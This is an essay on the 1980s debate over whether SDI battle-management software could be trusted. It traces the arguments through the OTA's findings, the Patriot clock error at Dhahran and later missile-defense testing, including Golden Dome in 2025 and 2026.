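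*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructs the main arguments from a video of the debate. Parnas said that his case did not depend on the program's size. He wanted to be about as confident in the defense as people are that their car will start, but for the reasons in his essays, he thought no one could be. According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, Weizenbaum also argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specification can't be known in advance.

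Seitz replied that everything depended on the design. He argued that people understand hierarchies well, and that a hierarchy divides easily into modules that programmers can build and test separately. Cohen suggested that the size of the software might even be an asset, and he cited the space shuttle as a large program that worked. Parnas answered that a president can't ask the Soviet Union to delay a war the way NASA can delay a launch, up to the last second.

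Bowyer thinks Parnas's argument is essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it. He simplifies their exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." That may be a fair summary of the debate, but not of the panel's written report, in which the main reason for decentralizing was to make testing possible. The report's weakness is that its test depends on the decentralized parts being independent of one another.

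Lipton went further than the report in a debate at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member who attended, described it in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and warned that his account might be biased. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher plan and proposed a system with no central battle management. Each platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from other platforms only as advice. Different vendors could write the software, and one platform could even run a program written by the KGB. Engineers could test each platform separately and add new ones at any time.

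Parnas replied that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it, and somebody has to make sure it works as a whole. He also thought the platforms would have to interact, because the defense problem was so hard that they would need all the information they could get. By then he had also told the Senate that his criticisms applied to decentralized designs.

He extended the point about independence to the layers of the defense. If three layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, and they fail independently, 80 warheads out of 10,000 get through. If the same 20 percent get past all three layers, 2,000 get through.

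Lipton compared his scheme to the American banking system, which consists of many autonomous parts and works reasonably well although nobody has tested it as a whole. Parnas told a story about a fraudulent check for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The check went back and forth between the banks until the money was gone. Lipton answered, correctly, that the banking system had not collapsed, which shows that a loosely connected system can survive a local fraud. But the banks had years to learn from such frauds, and a missile defense would not have that time.

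Parnas's objection about information is strongest for midcourse, with its decoys. For the boost phase, Lipton's scheme looks much more reasonable.

### The telephone network

The dispute reached a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 December 1985. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Parnas warned of catastrophic failure and that Cohen said programmers could write adequate software without breakthroughs. Cohen also suggested that critics were concentrating on software because progress in sensors and other technologies had undercut their older objections. This might explain why the critics shifted their focus, but it doesn't answer their objections about software.

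Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories who served on another SDI panel, told the senators that some critics were demanding perfection. He said that the American telephone system worked well despite occasional small failures, and that the network as a whole was more reliable than its individual parts. He argued that a missile defense could compensate for errors in the same way.

McCarthy (1985) had already made this comparison in his letter of 31 July. He wrote that AT&T's switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and that it had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. These numbers may be unreliable, because *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy's notes from three days earlier, describes the same program as about the length given in the Fletcher estimate, 10 million instructions.

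Parnas answered at the hearing that people had used the telephone system extensively and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. Congress's 1988 study likewise found that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after long use and many changes. A group of Bell Labs engineers rejected the comparison with the telephone system in a letter.

The Arms-Discussion Digest printed opinions from both sides that December. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought the worldwide telephone system might be more complex than SDI's battle management would ever be, though he did not claim that experience with telephones would necessarily apply to SDI. Barry Shein of Boston University had a friend who had written software at Bell in the 1970s and had many stories about its failures. A caller cut off at a Manhattan pay phone could not know that 25,000 other calls had dropped at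 the same moment, and by the time the caller redialled, a backup was usually running.

The telephone network is good evidence that a very large program can be useful despite containing errors, and critics who spoke as if every line had to be correct were wrong. But it gives little reason to think such a program would work in its first emergency. The network can also fail on a large scale. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's 114 long-distance switches, which all ran the same recently changed software, began to disable one another, disrupting service for about nine hours.

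### McCarthy's proofs and simulated battles

Besides making the telephone comparison, McCarthy wrote in a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write. This is true, and a fair reply to anyone who called the software impossible in principle. But Parnas mainly questioned how anyone would know that the code was correct.

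To find out, McCarthy suggested that programmers prove parts of the software correct, have computers check the proofs, and run simulated battles "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack". He expected the work to be hard. In the RISKS-FORUM Digest he recommended working out which bugs would be most serious, working hardest to avoid those, and having many people review the critical parts.

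Both methods need a description of the enemy, which is the difficulty Lin and Parnas had raised. *Computing for SDI* acknowledges this, since McCarthy wanted to connect the defense program to a simulated environment before trying to prove anything about it, and wanted the program to adapt if the model of enemy weapons was wrong. But programmers would also have to decide how wrong the model might be. A simulated attack with twice as many missiles as the Soviet Union owned would severely test the program's speed and capacity, but it would not test whether the programmers had judged the model's possible errors correctly.

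The Eastport panel also gave simulation a large role, and had better ideas about how to do it. It recommended several independent simulators, so that one could expose errors in another, and "red teams" to invent attacks. It also wanted engineers to feed simulated data to satellites already in orbit, to test the real equipment. These measures make it less likely that everyone shares the same wrong guess. Still, the panel wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing.

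The panel was more reserved than McCarthy about proofs. It thought them suitable for a few critical modules, such as the one that releases the weapons, but considered it more important to keep those modules simple. McCarthy seems to have come closer to this view. In 1985 he called mathematical verification "especially important" for SDI, but in his notes for a later *sdi debate* (1987) he wrote that the programme needed neither artificial intelligence nor automatic verification, although both might help.

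### "How good is good enough?"

Frederick Brooks thought that existing methods were good enough to build the software. He knew how difficult large software projects were, having managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a famous book on why such projects go wrong. He also asked "How good is good enough?", since a defense does not have to be perfect to be worth having.

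The Eastport panel agreed with Frederick Brooks about methods and quoted his advice about first versions: "Plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". The panel recommended building several prototypes, starting with about 25 person-years of work on each. SDIO could have followed Brooks's advice with these prototypes, but they would have faced only simulated attacks.

Brooks's question also raises a problem for SDI's supporters. If stopping half the warheads is good enough, a defense designed to stop 90 percent has a large margin. That margin helps if battle groups fail separately, a few at a time, but not if a shared flaw cuts the rate to 5 percent. A lower standard makes the software easier to build, but a president would still need reason to believe the software met it.

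### Would an uncertain defense still deter?

Some supporters replied that the president would not need to know whether the defense would work, because it would deter an attack if Soviet leaders could not be sure of getting past it. McCarthy wrote in his July notes that a defense need not be perfect to deter. In the RISKS-FORUM Digest, he observed that neither superpower had ever given in to the temptation to attack before the other's latest advance was ready, because the outcome was always uncertain and waiting looked better.

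The Eastport panel used a similar standard of success. It expected early deployments to make a Soviet attack more uncertain, not to be nearly perfect, and it thought a system of the 2000 to 2010 period might be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably assured of success. When Lin complained in *Science* about deterrence as the primary goal, Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, replied that the word appeared only three times in the report and that setting national policy was not the panel's task. But the panel had still assumed the more modest of Reagan's two goals, which matters because whether software is feasible depends on how well it has to work.

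Critics had two main objections to an uncertain defense. The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over 'Star Wars', CON* makes the first, that an attacker could add enough missiles to do the same damage as before. If the defense stops half the warheads, a country that wants 1,000 to arrive can launch 2,000. Worden answered for SDIO at Stanford with an argument about cost. A deployed warhead cost $20 million to $30 million, and SDIO expected this to rise to $100 million because the Soviets would need faster-burning rockets to escape the boost-phase weapons. It thought the defense could have a cost advantage of about ten to one. If so, adding missiles would be a losing strategy, but nobody had yet designed the defense whose cost SDIO was estimating.

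Parnas objected that uncertainty would affect the two countries differently. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he argued that an untrustworthy defense would not allow the United States to give up deterrence. At Stanford he added that Americans would act as if the defense did not exist and keep their nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume it worked and respond in ways bad for the United States.

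Supporters could accept that a Soviet planner would assume the defense works, since that assumption makes an attack less likely. But they could not then also promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. John Shore made this point in the RISKS-FORUM Digest, arguing that even if SDI worked perfectly, nobody could establish that it did, so offering to dismantle American missiles in exchange for it was absurd.

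## What did Congress's study and later missile defenses show?

Congress ordered its own study of SDI in a spending law for fiscal year 1986 and asked specifically whether anyone could meet the software requirements. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) finished a classified report in August 1987. It published an unclassified version in May 1988, after months of argument with the Pentagon about what to release. Three chapters on how the Soviet Union might evade or attack the defense stayed secret.

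Parnas and Seitz sat on the advisory panel with Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for Safeguard's software, and executives from several defense contractors. Members criticized drafts but did not have to endorse the conclusions, so the report isn't evidence that Parnas and Seitz had come to agree.

### A "significant probability" of catastrophic failure

By then, both sides accepted that the software would contain errors, so OTA asked about catastrophic failure, which it defined as performance at 10 percent or less of what people expected. A defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000, but not if it stopped 5,000. OTA admitted that the threshold was arbitrary, but using it avoided the argument about "error-free" code.

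OTA then listed what large, trusted software systems have in common, and checked SDI, Safeguard and the telephone network against the list.

| What makes people trust large software | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of hard everyday use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
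| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple design | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| A carefully controlled development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The United States built and deployed Safeguard. Its engineers thought they could do it because they had solved simpler versions of the problem before, going back to the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. SDI's engineers could draw on this experience only for the last part of a missile's flight, and nobody had ever built a boost-phase defense.

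The Eastport group hoped its decentralized design would turn the two "unknown" entries into "yes". OTA had doubts, because satellites that share less information need more complicated programs of their own, and a link that carries a little tracking data needs nearly the same procedures as one that carries a lot. The Eastport group had also not released the analysis behind its estimate that independent satellites would need only 20 percent more shots.

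OTA judged in Finding 7 that the defense had a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, of failing catastrophically in its first real battle. It gave no number and had no method for producing one.

It also raised the possibility that the software would never pass realistic tests in peacetime, though Lin's argument does not depend on this. To pass them, programmers would have to leave the software mostly unchanged for a while. But each new Soviet countermeasure would force them to change it, and the Soviets would choose the timing. Old programs also eventually reach a point where each repair adds, on average, at least one new error, and programmers then have to rewrite them. The US Navy had already rewritten one of its command systems from the 1960s at least five times.

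Finding 8 was that nobody had an adequate model for developing, testing and maintaining software of this kind.

SDIO officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the Pentagon had deployed other systems without testing them completely, such as the Minuteman missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defense system. The Eastport group had already used the missile comparison, which is weak because a Minuteman's job does not depend on what the enemy launches. Aegis had been used only in tests and simulations, and OTA considered its success still undetermined. The two examples show that the Pentagon had been willing to trust incompletely tested systems, but they don't show that it had good reason to.

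OTA described one way to measure how far a program can be trusted, by testing it on randomly chosen situations. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen battles ends in catastrophe, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. A computer could simulate 3,000 battles, but they would have to be a random sample of the battles that could really happen, and no one in the United States had a list of those.

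SDIO was nevertheless relying on simulation. Of the $276 million it had spent or planned to spend on battle management by mid-1987, about $78 million was for simulations and the technology for them, and $2.5 million was for new methods of making software dependable. OTA compared simulated use to a flight simulator and pointed out that nobody would license a pilot who had never flown a real plane.

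OTA left SDI's supporters one argument for relying on the software. A president and Congress could decide to trust software that had passed every available peacetime test, on the ground that its main purpose was deterrence. If deterrence worked, the software would never be needed in a war. The decision would be political, and OTA warned that its technical basis would be very uncertain.

### How SDI ended

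SDIO kept changing the design. Adams notes that by 1990 it was replacing the planned orbiting interceptors with "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors meant to find their targets largely by themselves. This design was closer to what Lipton had proposed at Stanford than to the Fletcher plan. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In May 1993 the Clinton administration declared SDI over and renamed the office.

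Nobody built the full system, so the prediction about its first battle was never tested. All the later evidence comes from smaller defenses.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to protect the area but never fired at the Scud. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the software, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the arithmetic.

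After the Patriot's radar picks up a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the missile is there, the system tracks it. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it was switched on. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The Patriot's 1970s computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tenth of a second came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

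This error is harmless for a few hours. But 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error adds up to about a third of a second. GAO's distances imply a target moving at around 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

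After about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and operating for only a few hours in one place, but in the desert a battery could stay in place for days. Israeli crews noticed the drift using data recorders attached to their Patriots, and their data reached the Army on 11 February. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They still released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software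 reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

The failure at Dhahran fits Lin's argument fairly closely. The programmers made a reasonable assumption about how people would use the system, which proved wrong in the first war against Scuds. Every battery that ran the same software for long enough would have had the same flaw. But an endurance test, which the Army ran afterwards, would have exposed it, so Dhahran is not an example of an error that no test could catch.

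The episode also shows how software improves during a war. Real use exposed the flaw, and programmers fixed it within five days, though the fix came too late for the soldiers at Dhahran. Programmers modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War. A nuclear attack would be over too quickly for such repairs.

### A minor glitch?

In 1997 the Pentagon set up an office for a more modest national defense, which would use ground-based interceptors against a small number of missiles. Its first successful interception, in 1999, provided little evidence about battle management. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target before it began steering itself. A test in July 2000 was to include a single decoy, which a column in Communications of the ACM described as ten times brighter than the real target,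 to make the two easier to tell apart. Neither the decoy nor the interceptor's last stage deployed properly, so the test did not show whether the software could distinguish the decoy from the target. The column called Parnas's 1985 arguments "all still valid".

In December 2004 an interceptor failed to leave the ground. General Henry Obering, who ran the programme, blamed a "very minor computer software glitch" (Lewis, 2005, *Missile Defense Software*). Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, disagreed. He thought the data line connecting the interceptor's parts was too slow for the amount of information it had to carry, which was "like trying to go 3,000 mph on shoe leather".

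Obering was probably right that the fault was easy to fix, since an interceptor of the same general design hit its target in September 2006. But even a minor error can have a large effect, because a glitch that keeps one interceptor on the ground could do the same to every interceptor that runs the same program.

Mark Halpern, a programmer for almost fifty years, confidently defended the software in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005). He argued that programs are full of bugs because customers won't pay for better ones. Microsoft Word cost about $200, and he guessed that a thoroughly debugged version would cost nearer $2,000, which he would not have paid. But he thought a government that wanted to survive a nuclear attack would pay. It could spend years building tools and test facilities before anyone wrote the main program, and the result could be "virtually bug-free". He added that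 software never wears out and always gives the same response to the same input under the same conditions.

Halpern is persuasive about ordinary bugs, and he could quote Parnas as saying that the biggest gains would come from using old ideas properly. But he defines dependability as reacting consistently to given inputs, so a program that mistakes a new decoy for a warhead every time counts as dependable by his definition. He also concedes that software becomes dependable after "some real-world experience", and that revising a program makes it as shaky as it was before release. Lin and Parnas could have agreed with both statements. Halpern was also considering an easier defense, against a few missiles from a country like North Korea, which he thought would not have good decoys for some years.

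### Missile defense in 2025 and 2026

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office Coyle once ran, still evaluates these systems. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its report for fiscal year 2025, concludes that the ground-based interceptors have demonstrated they can defend the country against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". None of the homeland-defense tests it lists for that year included a real interception. In the most relevant test, a new radar tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and computers simulated the rest.

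Two of DOT&E's top five problems would have been familiar in 1985. The targets and computer models do not represent enemy missiles realistically enough, and adversaries are developing new missiles faster than the testers can model them. Independent reviewers have not yet approved enough of the simulations. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, February 2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, SDIO's successor, had withdrawn money from a modelling project. Live tests can't make up for these shortcomings because, as DOT&E acknowledges elsewhere, safety, security, cost and logistics limit them.

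Two critics, Lamb and Grego (2025), were harsher, writing in *Golden Dome* that no American system had shown it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Their claim is compatible with DOT&E's verdict, since the tests used simpler conditions.

Golden Dome is the closest thing to a revival of SDI. In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced that this national shield, which would include weapons in space, would be complete within three years for $175 billion, Scientific American reported. Its scope has been unclear. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defense against strikes on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states, a much narrower goal than stopping everything Russia could launch.

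The programme's managers seem to take the software seriously. Its first two large tests, one of them in June 2026, focused on the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Nine companies are helping to develop the command network, and the programme's deputy head described the design as "absolutely based on disaggregation", which sounds similar to what the Eastport group recommended. Larger tests are planned if Congress funds them. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that in November the programme was still running on fiscal 2026 funds. Military leaders also want artificial intelligence to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The Pentagon has not published the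 design, so outsiders can't yet judge how tightly the parts depend on one another.

Lin is now a research scholar at Stanford, where he works on technology and national security. He seems to have taken no public position on Golden Dome.

### Does combat supply the missing exercise?

Smaller defenses have now seen a lot of combat. Israel's Iron Dome has shot down many rockets, and American systems operated throughout the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. DOT&E reports that analysing such events has been "highly valuable" for improving the software and deciding what to test next. Obering, now retired, credits missile defenses with saving hundreds of lives or more in the Middle East. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026), he also argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s.

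The answer in the first row of OTA's table is now "Yes" for regional defenses. Programmers have seen these systems fail and succeed against real missiles, and have had time between attacks to change them. Lin's argument does not mean that no missile defense could ever earn trust.

Some of this experience would carry over to a national shield, because Golden Dome will include several existing systems. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the new command system could also spread to American forces overseas. Parts of it might then see combat before they had to defend the United States, which is probably the best answer to Lin so far.

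It is still a partial answer, because a regional war would not test the software that aims weapons in orbit at hundreds of rising missiles, or that sorts warheads from Russian decoys while nuclear explosions disturb the sensors. Experience with Iranian missiles applies mostly to Iranian missiles. Russia and China can also study each war and adapt, and they have no reason to reveal their best decoys beforehand.

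### What program proofs can do now

Mathematical proof is the other possible substitute. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and a computer checked every step. Other researchers have since proved compilers and widely used encryption code correct.

Such proofs are most useful when people can state the requirement completely without knowing what an enemy will do. For example, "No program may alter another program's memory" holds even against attacks nobody has thought of. Proofs could therefore help a good deal with cyber-attack, another of DOT&E's five problems. But to express "Never mistake a decoy for a warhead" mathematically, someone has to describe the enemy's decoys. Brooks, who thought SDI's software was feasible, agreed with Parnas about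 this limit of proofs. In a passage that OTA quotes, he called getting the specification right the hardest part of the work. Making proofs cheaper to produce, or extending them to 10 million lines, would not make the specification easier to get right.

Dhahran is a good test of the idea. Suppose the Patriot's programmers had proved that the range gate would stay on target for up to eight hours of continuous running. The proof would have been correct, but the battery would still have missed the Scud because it had been running for longer than that. However, the programmers would have had to write the eight-hour limit in the specification, where somebody in the Army might have noticed it.
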